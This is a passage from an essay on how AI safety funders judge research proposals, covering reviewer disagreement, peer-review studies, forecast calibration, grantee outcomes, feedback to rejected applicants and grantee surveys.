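| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

On their own, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion didn't improve this overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons.

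The test was harder than a grant investigation in some ways. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, and some proposals fell outside their specialities. Several rounds of filtering had also removed many of the weak proposals that would have been easy to reject.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A program officer who spends a month on a proposal should avoid most of these problems. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work on other models, and another 21% from how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success. These are close to differences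 in taste, and more reading time might not settle them.

### What 77% agreement means

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's preference 77% of the time, rising to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

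So even when one expert is confident that a proposal is much better than another, a second expert's scores point the other way in almost a quarter of cases. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often a lone judge would be wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each judge independently finds it with probability *q*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77,

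which makes *q* about 87%. A majority of three such judges would be right about 95% of the time. For the unfiltered preferences, where agreement before discussion was 53%, the same formula makes a single judge right 62% of the time and a majority of three right 68% of the time.

On these assumptions, one judge is fairly reliable when the difference in quality is large, and extra judges help somewhat. When the difference is small, one judge is wrong nearly four times in ten, and adding two more barely helps. The assumptions are generous, though. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, perhaps from training in the same programmes, they will agree more often than they are right.

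The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preferences 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, and with only 92 pairs, each score was uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had told judges not to focus on.

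Two of the models that scored near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

This result doesn't show that models have worse taste than people. A reader pointed out that the people could talk to each other before answering and the models couldn't. The test also counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even if the project it chose would have worked out better. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have avoided this problem by scoring judgments against experimental results. Many of the questions that AI safety grantmakers face have no such results, though.

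### Two committees and the same papers

Machine learning researchers have run much larger tests of agreement on finished papers. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%.

The committees agreed on 74% of papers, but they would have agreed on most papers even by chance. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers by lottery would disagree on only about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). The actual committees disagreed less than that, but one committee still rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

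The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The organisers also found that accepting fewer papers would have made the choice more arbitrary. A funder with a very high bar faces the same difficulty, because it has to distinguish the best proposals from others nearly as good.

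These committees read finished papers with results, whereas a grantmaker has only a plan. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications, with several reviewers reading each one. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications, so an applicant's score depended more on who read the application than on what was in it.

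The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. Reviewers might have agreed much more if the sample had included some hopeless proposals. The experiment still fairly tests whether reviewers can rank good proposals, which a funder has to do when it can't afford all of them.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers who disagree a lot could still be useful if their average score predicted which projects succeed. Two studies of NIH grants used much of the same data but reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

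Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar publication records, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. Reviewers therefore seemed to learn something from the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

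In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%. They reported that the scores poorly predicted which of these grants would be more productive. They considered this group more relevant because by then the NIH often funded only about one application in ten.

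Both findings can be true because of range restriction, where a measure looks less useful when everyone in the sample already scores well on it. Suppose scores and results follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, so that scores account for 25% of the variation in results. If the funder supports only the top-scoring 10%, the correlation among the winners falls to about 0.23, and scores account for only 5% of the variation. The reviewers are as good as before, but the sample no longer includes the weak proposals they were best at spotting.

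Fang and colleagues' result shows that reviewers have trouble ranking applications that are all strong, but not that reviewers are useless. A funder therefore shouldn't read much into small score differences near its cutoff, and some funders choose among applications there by lottery. Li and Agha's sample, like Fang and colleagues', contained only funded grants, so neither study shows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

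Cortes and Lawrence could follow rejected papers because authors usually submit them elsewhere. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they looked up what had happened to papers submitted to the 2014 conference. Rejected papers with higher scores later received more citations, but scores did not predict citations among accepted papers. The reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising the best ones.

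This is a problem for the argument for hits-based giving, which depends on someone being able to recognise exceptional projects. Defenders could answer that these studies tested panels and average scores, and that one unusually good officer might see what a panel misses. The studies don't rule that out, but they give a funder no reason to assume that its own officer is unusually good.

### Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff

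Open Philanthropy has tested its own staff's predictions. Officers recommending a grant could add forecasts to the write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these forecasts across all the causes the organisation funded. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

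Staff were mostly well calibrated. For example, events they considered 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were eight of these, so presumably five came true. If each had really been 95% likely, the chance of three or more failing would have been less than 1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A reader of the study suggested that officers might exaggerate their confidence to win approval for a grant.

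Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. Suppose ten grantees each promise to hire a research director by June, and five do. One officer gave every grantee a 50% chance. Another gave 80% to five grantees, four of whom made the hire, and 20% to the other five, one of whom did. Both officers are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguished the grantees who were more likely to make the hire from those who were less likely.

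The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The officer who always says 50% scores 0.25. The other has eight forecasts with a gap of 0.2 and two with a gap of 0.8, so she scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16.

Open Philanthropy's staff had a Brier score of 0.217. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 68% or a 32% chance of happening would get about the same score. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on different questions.

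Prieto noted that officers typically made these forecasts in seconds or minutes. A colleague thought people could become well calibrated just by reflecting on how much they know, whereas telling likely events from unlikely ones takes research. The scores therefore probably understate how well officers could forecast if they tried harder. It isn't obvious that they should, since that would leave less time for their investigations.

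Other features of the data could make the officers look better than they were. They chose what to forecast and usually judged for themselves whether their forecasts had come true, often after asking the grantee what had happened. They hadn't yet judged 487 forecasts that were due, many of them for grants awaiting a renewal decision. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, perhaps only because officers avoided long-range questions they found too hard.

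GiveWell, which mainly funds global health programmes, later similarly checked the 660 grant forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023. It had results for 198 of them. The overall score was reasonable, but GiveWell concluded that it still had a lot to do before forecasting became really useful.

### Why accurate forecasts don't prove good taste

Most of Prieto's examples concern what a grantee will do, such as hiring analysts within three months or having staff in two European countries. An officer who predicts these things accurately understands the organisations she funds, but she may still have chosen the wrong research for them to do.

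A grantmaker can forecast results accurately and still fund projects that achieve little. Suppose an officer funds ten interpretability projects and gives each an 80% chance of producing a working tool within a year. Eight do, so her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but all eight tools could stop working on the next generation of models. Another officer might fund ten stranger projects and correctly expect only three to produce anything, and one of the three might change how companies test their models. Comparing the accuracy of their forecasts wouldn't show that the second officer's grants had achieved more. If the funder rewarded accuracy, both officers would have a reason to choose predictable projects, even though hits-based giving requires funding risky ones.

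Some forecasts come closer to testing taste. One officer gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. This forecast tests whether the officer can predict an expert's opinion, and TASTE suggests that a different expert might well have disagreed. Another forecast gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, but the officer who makes such a forecast usually has a large say in the renewal decision.

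A real test of taste would measure whether one line of research reduced the danger from AI more than another would have. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants depended on some judgments about tangible results in the near future and on others that were far more speculative. The speculative ones are very hard to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found that past forecasters had often been too vague for anyone to say whether they were right.

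Forecasts attached to grants also leave out the proposals an officer rejected, so her forecasting record wouldn't show it if she turned down the best project of the year.

### What became of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

An outsider can look at what grantees went on to do instead of checking forecasts. Nuño Sempere (2021) did this for the Long-Term Future Fund in *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, which assessed 36 grants worth about $804,000 and sorted them by how their results compared with what one might have expected.

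| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 11 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 13 | $287,900 |

Sempere could judge 23 of the 36 grants, and 17 of those (74%) met or exceeded expectations. The share for all 36 could be anywhere from 47% to 83%, depending on how the other 13 turned out. People tend to publicise their successes, so grants that left little trace are more likely to have disappointed, although some useful work is private.

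The categories also measure success against expectations rather than against other uses of the money. A modest project that goes as planned counts as a success, even if the fund rejected a much better one. One person made all the ratings, and given how often the TASTE researchers disagreed, a second evaluator would probably have moved several grants to other categories.

Still, the exercise needed few resources, and it had an outside marker, which Open Philanthropy's forecasts lacked. A funder could combine the two methods. Before any results came in, an officer would record which project in each pair of newly funded projects she expected to prove more valuable. Three years later, researchers who didn't know her choices would compare the finished work. They might still share her biases, but they would be judging results instead of plans.

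Such a test is difficult because it requires many grants. A funder would need about 200 pairs, or 400 grants, to distinguish an officer who picks the better project 60% of the time from one who is guessing. Coefficient Giving's technical team made just over 200 grants in 2025. At that pace, the team would reach 400 in about two years, but one of its three investigators, making a third of its grants, would need nearly six.

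## What rejected applicants are told

After an officer rejects her proposal, a researcher has to decide within weeks whether to revise it, take it to another funder or give up. She can't wait years to see whether the officer was right. Knowing the reasons for the rejection would help her decide, but AI safety funders seldom give them.

### Funders' policies

Coefficient Giving usually promises applicants a prompt reply but not an explanation. In its AI governance call, which closed in January 2026, it planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest, so that staff could concentrate on the best ones and answer everyone quickly. It had the same policy on rejected proposals in a call for AI forecasting tools that closed less than two weeks later. In its 2025 technical call, it told some applicants to revise and resubmit, and kept the form open to them for three months after the deadline.

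Two other programmes, both run by Coefficient Giving, have a target for replies but no stated policy on feedback. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* pays for training, events and similar work. *Career development and transition funding* supported individuals until BlueDot took over career grants in September.

| Programme | Target for a reply | Feedback for those turned down |
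|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Two weeks, then about two months after a full proposal | Some could revise and resubmit |
| AI governance | Three weeks, then three more after a full proposal | None on most expressions of interest |
| AI for forecasting | Six to eight weeks | None in most cases |
| Capacity building | Three months for most decisions | No stated policy |
| Career development | Six weeks | No stated policy |

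The forecasting call shows why a rejection without reasons is hard to interpret. Less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. An applicant rejected after that couldn't tell whether staff doubted her idea or no longer had the money for it.

The FTX Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, told rejected applicants even less. It received about 1,700 applications to its open call that year and turned down more than 1,600 without detailed feedback.

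The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly sent rejected applicants a standard letter, though its managers occasionally discussed a decision with an applicant who asked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives some applicants anonymous comments from its recommenders and allows one round of questions about them. One applicant recalled being told that SFF gave detailed feedback only to a certain top share of the applications it rejected, and that theirs was not among them. The applicant dropped the project in that form and later thought this had been the right decision.

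### The letters to the Center for AI Policy

The most detailed public record of such rejections comes from Green-Lowe. In the last post of his 2025 series, he published the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP's) correspondence with five funders.

Open Philanthropy's final letter is the most informative. Its staff thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and found its lobbying record better than they had first believed. But they held lobbying groups to an "especially high bar", because donors for such groups are scarce, and they doubted CAIP's political skills. They also thought CAIP's strengths didn't match its activities, since it was good at working out detailed policies and, to some extent, at informing policymakers, both of which an ordinary charity could do.

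In its AI governance funding call, Coefficient Giving listed six considerations: the project's theory of change (how it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe), the applicant's track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Green-Lowe found at most three of them in the letter. The comment on lobbying concerns CAIP's track record, and the one about mismatched strengths could concern its theory of change or its cost-effectiveness. He found nothing on strategic judgment, risks or scale, although staff mentioned "heightened sensitivities" around lobbying groups, which may be a discreet reference to risk. Staff described the list as incomplete and said they judged applications as a whole, so they may have considered all six without mentioning each one in the letter.

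Green-Lowe objected that the letter contained no scores, benchmarks or numbers, but it was more informative than he allowed. It showed that staff liked the work a charity could do and doubted the lobbying, which is a fairly clear hint that a charity drafting AI policy would have had a better chance. He couldn't learn from it how far CAIP had fallen short, what lobbying record would have been enough, or why staff doubted its political skills, so he had no way to correct them if they had misjudged those skills.

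Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors couldn't fund every promising AI policy project. It didn't expect to find money for CAIP for at least a few months, and probably not before the end of the year. Green-Lowe could plan around that timetable, but he couldn't tell whether Longview's staff or its donors had preferred other projects. Macroscopic's president wrote only that the organisation had consulted some of its advisers and decided against a grant.

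SFF's recommenders were more candid. One admitted that they weren't a Washington insider and relied mainly on what people there said. Another found more excellent American policy groups than they could fund. Some thought other groups had done more to change policy but didn't name the changes.

LTFF sent its standard letter in March 2024 and blamed the lack of feedback on the number of applications. Green-Lowe also asked three people at the fund about their views:

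- One thought political advocacy generally unpromising and repeatedly offered to write up the objections, but never did.
- Another didn't know enough about CAIP's recent work to have a strong view.
- The third worried that CAIP was confusing unreliable AI with AI that might wipe out humanity, and that it would give up clarity for influence. Green-Lowe cited three articles in which CAIP had openly discussed human extinction, but got no direct response.

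LTFF approved grants by averaging its managers' scores, so it may not have had a single reason to give him.

Only Green-Lowe's side is public, and he chose what to print while defending an organisation that had run out of money. In his favour, he printed Open Philanthropy's final letter in full and sent the funders a draft a week before publication so they could correct errors. But the funders haven't published their own assessments of CAIP, so outsiders can't check whether the letters gave the real reasons. Open Philanthropy mentioned none of the problems that a former CAIP employee described, such as hiring too quickly. Its staff may not have cared about them, or may have been too polite to bring them up.

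Apart Research, an AI safety research group, made a related complaint in 2025 about grants it had received. It attributed its last-minute fundraising partly to limited engagement from Open Philanthropy, and thought it had been "somewhat unlucky with the depth of grant reviews and feedback". A group that needs donors has a reason to blame bad luck instead of its own work. But Apart also regretted missing the chance to respond to the reviewers' uncertainties. Sharing such doubts is courteous, and it can also improve the decision by letting the grant officer hear the applicant's answer.

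### The case against detailed feedback

In 2022, a part-time fund manager at LTFF argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. The manager enjoyed giving feedback and was sad about the conclusion.

According to this argument, a quick comment seldom changes a plan much. Turning a rejected proposal into an excellent one would take careful reading and several calls, and a grantmaker could use those hours to find somebody with a better project. The manager later wrote that LTFF would ideally give more feedback if it had about three times the staff, but that faster decisions and more readers per application should come first.

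Applicants can accept these points about long comments and still object when a funder gives no comments at all. Even a single sentence may persuade someone to stop working on a hopeless project.

The manager also found that when LTFF rejected a proposal after seriously considering it, this was usually because the applicant seemed wrong for the project, which is awkward to tell someone. Another person who had read applications added that most were closer to making no sense than to needing one more improvement. In reply, a commenter suggested impersonal ratings and said it was patronising to protect applicants from bad news.

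An interviewer for TripleByte, a programmer recruitment company that gave every candidate feedback, pointed out that people who aren't told why they were rejected will invent a reason. Most of the theories the interviewer had heard from rejected applicants in effective altruism, the movement many AI safety funders come from, were very cynical. Even imperfect feedback is therefore useful if it is more accurate than the applicant's own guess.

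Applicants may also follow a funder's advice too closely because the funder has the money. This is a serious worry because the researchers in the TASTE study agreed little more often than chance, so an applicant who rewrites her proposal to please one reviewer may well displease the next. SFF's comments reduce this danger, since an applicant who sees its recommenders disagree has less reason to defer to any one of them. An applicant who gets no feedback can overreact too, if she takes a narrow rejection as proof that her idea is worthless.

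Rejections made for confidential reasons are the hardest to explain. LTFF's managers sometimes relied on a warning from another grantmaker, or on credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or mistreatment of colleagues. Explaining such a rejection could expose whoever had come forward. But if the fund explained all its other rejections, an applicant who got no explanation could infer that somebody had accused her of something.

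But most rejections aren't like this. Among the examples the manager gave, perhaps the most common reason was that an earlier grant had produced mediocre results, which LTFF could have told the grantee without exposing anyone. Secrecy can also leave mistakes uncorrected, because applicants can't clear up suspicions they don't know about. The manager once began to investigate concerns about an applicant's history, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person. As far as the manager could tell, none of the concerns proved justified.

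The Future Fund's staff also feared angry posts on Twitter and threats of lawsuits. Even if one letter in 1,000 caused trouble, a fund that sent 1,600 would have about an 80% chance of at least one incident. The TripleByte interviewer thought these fears were greatly exaggerated, because the company had given feedback on a massive scale without such problems. But a famous fund may attract more hostility than a recruitment company.

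### The cost in hours

LTFF received about 911 applications in 2023 and funded 196 of them, or 22%. Spending half an hour on feedback for each of the other 715 would have taken about 358 hours, or nine full working weeks, and most of the fund's managers had other jobs. Shorter comments, or comments for fewer applicants, would have taken much less time.

| Feedback | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Half an hour for all 715 | 358 hours |
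| Half an hour for the best fifth of the 715 | 72 hours |
| Two minutes for all 715 | 24 hours |
| 30 seconds for all 715 | 6 hours |

How much giving feedback would reduce the number of grants depends on how long evaluations take. If LTFF's managers spent an average of three hours on each application, half an hour of feedback per rejection would reduce the number they could handle in the same time by 12%. If they spent one hour, it would fall by 28%. A defender of the Future Fund guessed that proper feedback might lower an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, and said a 20% chance without feedback was probably better than a 10% chance with it. That guess is plausible if a fund's managers read applications quickly and write long explanations, but not if they give feedback by ticking boxes for 30 seconds.

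Applicants' time matters too. Coefficient Giving expected a full AI governance proposal to take two to six hours. If a grantmaker's hour is worth five of an applicant's, half an hour spent on feedback is worthwhile if it saves the applicant at least two and a half hours. It could save that much if she then decides not to write another proposal that had no chance of funding.

### Cheaper ways to explain a decision

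It takes almost no extra work for a funder that already scores applications to tell each applicant roughly where she ranked, as SFF did. NAPIC, a British research centre for alternative proteins, gives everyone feedback and invites applicants who score above 50% to resubmit. Those who score lower can apply again only with a substantially different project. A score band helps an applicant decide whether to persist, but not what to change.

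Acceptance rates help rejected applicants judge how much to read into a rejection. One person considering applying to LTFF would have guessed a success rate a tenth of the real one. But the rates are a poor way to compare funders. LTFF's 22% acceptance rate counted withdrawn and clearly irrelevant applications, so a serious applicant's chances were better than that. The Future Fund accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, although the LTFF manager thought its bar was, if anything, substantially lower than LTFF's in 2023.

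Figures for each stage are more useful. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The call drew 474 applications, of which 111 reached the second stage. Its careers team funded 28, and other teams expected to fund up to 16 more. The first stage therefore eliminated 77% of applicants, and between 25% and 40% of those who passed it could expect a grant. Staff also described what they had funded and what had surprised them. Coefficient Giving had warned that it couldn't give individual feedback to the organisations it declined, so for many of them this summary was probably the only explanation. Coefficient Giving could publish the same figures for its AI safety calls without revealing anything about a particular applicant.

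Reason codes make feedback more personal. TripleByte's interviewers ticked boxes during the interview, for example when a candidate used a debugging tool badly, and the candidate automatically received a prepared paragraph of advice on each point. Once the paragraphs were written, this took about 30 seconds per candidate. An AI safety funder could have codes for a project outside its scope, a team that didn't seem able to do the work, and a good project that fell just below the bar. It could also publish how many applications received each code. The British Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Ideas and Pioneers Fund* reports that 10% of first-round applications were ineligible and lists the most common mistakes.

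Other funders write one document for all applicants. Applicants to an Australian government programme received the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Future Drought Fund* (2026), which gives the number of applications as 89. Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *Acting on feedback* describes how another British foundation, which can't write individually about every expression of interest, revised its feedback to reflect how staff make decisions. For one fund, it also gave examples of what had made the shortlisted applications a strong fit.

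More unusually, LTFF published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show where its bar was without identifying anyone. One list had nine, from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. Each described the applicant's record, which gave newcomers a standard to compare themselves with. But LTFF wrote the list partly to attract donors. As one reader complained, it didn't indicate which grants had been rejected, so applicants could see how good a borderline proposal was but couldn't tell what had decided the outcome.

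### Guessing at a funder's taste

Applicants who get no reasons try to work out a funder's taste from its decisions. One commenter said that at a typical lunch, AI safety researchers complain that everyone is confused by Open Philanthropy's funding policy.

Rejected applicants can be badly wrong when they guess why they were turned down. The LTFF manager often heard that the fund didn't support a certain subject or place, when it had usually just doubted the people who applied. Suppose LTFF turned down three proposals on cooperation between AI agents because none of the applicants could program well enough. If they told their friends that the fund wasn't interested in the subject, a fourth researcher who could do the work might never apply. The managers would see no good proposals on cooperation, and less of this research would get done even though nobody at the fund wanted that. If the fund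 had explained the three rejections, it might have received the fourth proposal.

Clear reasons can steer research even more strongly. If Coefficient Giving told every interpretability applicant that its staff preferred practical uses, many would propose practical uses, including some who thought other work more important. This is a drawback of feedback when one funder supplies most of the field's philanthropic money. Officers can reduce it by saying whether they see a flaw in the proposal or simply have different tastes, so that a researcher who disagrees with them knows to look elsewhere for funding.

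Funders may also have preferences they haven't noticed. More than 140 grantmakers have signed the commitments to open and trusting grantmaking in *Trusts and foundations*, from the British research charity IVAR. *Trusts and foundations* suggests that funders review all rejected applications after each round to look for rules they hadn't identified. An AI safety funder that did this might find, for example, that it had never supported a conceptual project by someone its staff didn't already know.

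### How other funders read a rejection

An unexplained rejection can also damage an organisation's standing with its existing supporters. After the Future Fund's open call, people with a stake in at least one established organisation asked its leaders what the rejection implied about the project and their fitness to run it. The fund had given the leaders no reasons they could share.

In 2023, the LTFF manager warned new donors about adverse selection, where the projects still looking for money are disproportionately those that well-informed funders have already turned down. Several donors had told one of the manager's colleagues that they had backed a project because they were confident LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. The colleague checked and found that LTFF had already rejected some of these projects.

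A commenter from Manifund was less worried, because missing one enormous success can be worse than funding many failures. Suppose among 100 projects, one is worth 1,000 points, four do 100 points of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them gains 600 points. But if two are worth 1,000 points each and three do 1,000 points of harm each, funding all of them loses 1,000. A donor should therefore take other funders' rejections more seriously in areas where a bad project could do great harm, such as political advocacy or research on dangerous capabilities.

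The reason for a rejection matters even more. A rejection for faked data should deter almost any other donor. But if LTFF turned a project down because it couldn't find anyone to judge the subject, the rejection is no evidence against the project, and a donor who knows the subject has good reason to look at it. An applicant who knows why the first funder refused can also tell the second one and explain what she has changed.

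Funders sometimes share their reasons with each other privately. By 2023, LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had done so fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection limited what they could share. The commenter from Manifund said it had consulted other funders on only two of about 20 grants, mostly to avoid bothering them too often.

Such checks can catch a dishonest applicant whom a single funder would miss, but they also make funders' judgments less independent. One critic pointed out that three of the LTFF manager's examples depended on subjective judgments, including those of a single scientist and an acquaintance, and wanted other funders to judge such cases for themselves. The manager, too, thought funders should be much slower to share doubts about an applicant's competence than about her character. Another reader was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things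 they wouldn't tell the applicant.

Funders could share more facts about applicants and fewer judgements of their work. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader suggested telling SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons for a funding gap applied to each of its applicants. SFF's recommenders would then know when an organisation lacked funding only because a grant officer had been too busy to consider it, and could still judge its work for themselves.

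## Surveys and testimony on dependence on one funder

A researcher who finds her grant officer slow or dismissive can't easily tell whether the officer, the funder or her own project is the problem. If that funder supplies most of the money in her field, she also has good reason not to complain. Confidential surveys can partly address both problems, and the largest ones cover foundations outside AI safety.

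### Different officers at the same foundation

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American nonprofit, surveys grantees on behalf of foundations. *Luck of the Draw*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2007, presented CEP's analysis of ratings by 2,040 grantees, who dealt with 129 program officers at 17 foundations. Grantees' own expectations and circumstances explained the largest share of the variation in ratings. But on many questions, such as how fair and responsive grantees found the foundation, ratings depended more on the program officer than on the foundation.

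At the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, grantees' ratings of officers' responsiveness ranged from 5.7 to 6.9 out of 7. Grantees rate most funders highly, so a foundation that scored 5.7 would be in roughly the bottom 5%, while one that scored 6.9 would be near the very top.

Some of the gap is probably luck. Suppose 20 equally responsive officers each have 16 grantees, the average in the study, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The highest and lowest officers' averages would differ by about 0.9 points by chance alone. CEP's statistical model allows for this, so the result for all 17 foundations is more reliable than the range at one of them.

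Officers with low ratings may also have had more difficult grantees. CEP's researchers thought this unlikely, because officers and their bosses rarely offered it as an excuse. That is weak evidence, since an officer may not know how her grantees compare with her colleagues'.

*Relationships Matter* (Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant, 2017) repeated the analysis with 11,234 responses about 508 officers at 61 foundations. The officer again mattered more than the foundation for the overall relationship, and also for the time grantees spent on paperwork and other requirements. The foundation mattered more for whether grantees received unrestricted money. The two mattered about equally for the pressure grantees felt to change their priorities, which is the question closest to steering.

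These comparisons leave out the differences between grantees. If grantees accounted for 80% of the variation in ratings, officers for 13% and foundations for 7%, officers would account for 65% of the remaining 20%. Under CEP's rule, that is enough to conclude that the officer matters more than the foundation, even though most of the variation comes from grantees. The ratings are also a poor measure of how well officers choose research, because an officer can reply to grantees quickly and still fund the wrong experiments.

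One grantee quoted in *Working Well With Grantees* (Buteau and Buchanan, 2013) wanted to be able to switch officers when a relationship wasn't working. That would be hard to arrange on Coefficient Giving's small technical team. If an interpretability researcher fell out with the officer who knew her subject best, there might be nobody suitable to switch to.

### Who answers the surveys

When a foundation commissions a survey from CEP, it provides a list of its grantees. CEP emails them a link and a promise of confidentiality, asks about 50 questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7, and combines the answers before the foundation sees the ratings. It then compares the results with those of more than 350 other funders. About half of the 20 largest American foundations use these surveys, according to a count in Stid (2026), in *Philanthropy in Prose*. Stid wants them to publish the results themselves,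 not just their own interpretation. The Packard Foundation has surveyed its grantees this way ten times since 2002, and 658 organisations answered in 2025.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) also surveys rejected applicants. In 2025, those rejected by Britain's Paul Hamlyn Foundation rated it 4.48 out of 7 for fairness, lower than the scores of about two-thirds of other funders, according to CEP's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Paul Hamlyn Foundation*. Only 47% of those who asked for feedback received it, compared with 64% at a typical funder. The foundation's rejected applicants also reported more pressure to change their priorities than those at about 85% of other funders.

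The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) compared these results with the views of other funders' rejected applicants, who were presumably disappointed too, so disappointment alone can't explain them. CEP's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the William Penn Foundation* (2026) also reports positive views among people whom that foundation had turned down, which shows that rejection doesn't always produce bad reviews.

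In the Paul Hamlyn Foundation's public reply, *Listening and learning*, Gillan-Thomas (2026) accepted that the foundation's application forms took too much work and promised to simplify them. But she said detailed feedback for every applicant would take too much staff time, so the foundation would concentrate on those who got further in the process.

People who don't get a grant are also less likely to answer surveys. The table includes two surveys in which GiveWell asked people about their experience of taking part in its grant investigations.

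| Survey | Group | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Hamlyn Foundation, 2025 | Grantees | 60% |
| Paul Hamlyn Foundation, 2025 | Rejected applicants | 32% |
| GiveWell, 2024 | Investigation led to a grant | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| GiveWell, 2024 | No grant | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| GiveWell, 2025 | Investigation led to a grant | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| GiveWell, 2025 | No grant | 5 of 22 (23%) |

After the 2024 survey, a reader asked whether people who had received grants were more likely to respond. GiveWell answered that the response rates were roughly the same for people with and without grants, but warned that four people were too few for strong conclusions. A year later, the two groups' response rates were far apart.

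In 2025, 80 of the 122 people GiveWell surveyed responded, and their average satisfaction was 4.6 out of 5. That average is almost no guide to the views of people who got no grant, most of whom could have been unhappy without it showing. If those with a grant gave an average of 4.7 and those without gave 3, the 80 responses would still average about 4.6, and the average would have fallen only to 4.4 if all 122 people had answered. The 17 unsuccessful applicants who didn't reply may have been angry, worried about a future application, or not interested.

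GiveWell also invited only people whose proposals it had investigated. Manzione of CEP pointed out that CEP's applicant surveys similarly leave out applicants whom a funder rejects after a short initial letter, and that funders who seek out their own grantees have no rejected applicants to survey. Both gaps apply to Coefficient Giving, so a standard applicant survey would miss many of the people the funder had turned down or never approached.

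### Surveys by AI safety funders

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Longview don't appear to have published a comparable survey. Coefficient Giving has at least collected this kind of feedback. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes a periodic survey that allowed or required grantees to answer anonymously, but gives no results.

EA Funds, the parent organisation of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had an anonymous feedback form for applicants, and a staff member posted the average scores in an online discussion. Applicants gave 4.67 out of 5 for the process overall and 4.58 for its speed, but the staff member didn't know what share of applicants had filled in the form. In the same discussion, an applicant described waiting four months while emails went unanswered, and knew of a couple of others with similar problems. The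 staff member acknowledged that the averages might not fully reflect applicants' experiences, because a small number of very long delays and missed messages caused most of the bad ones.

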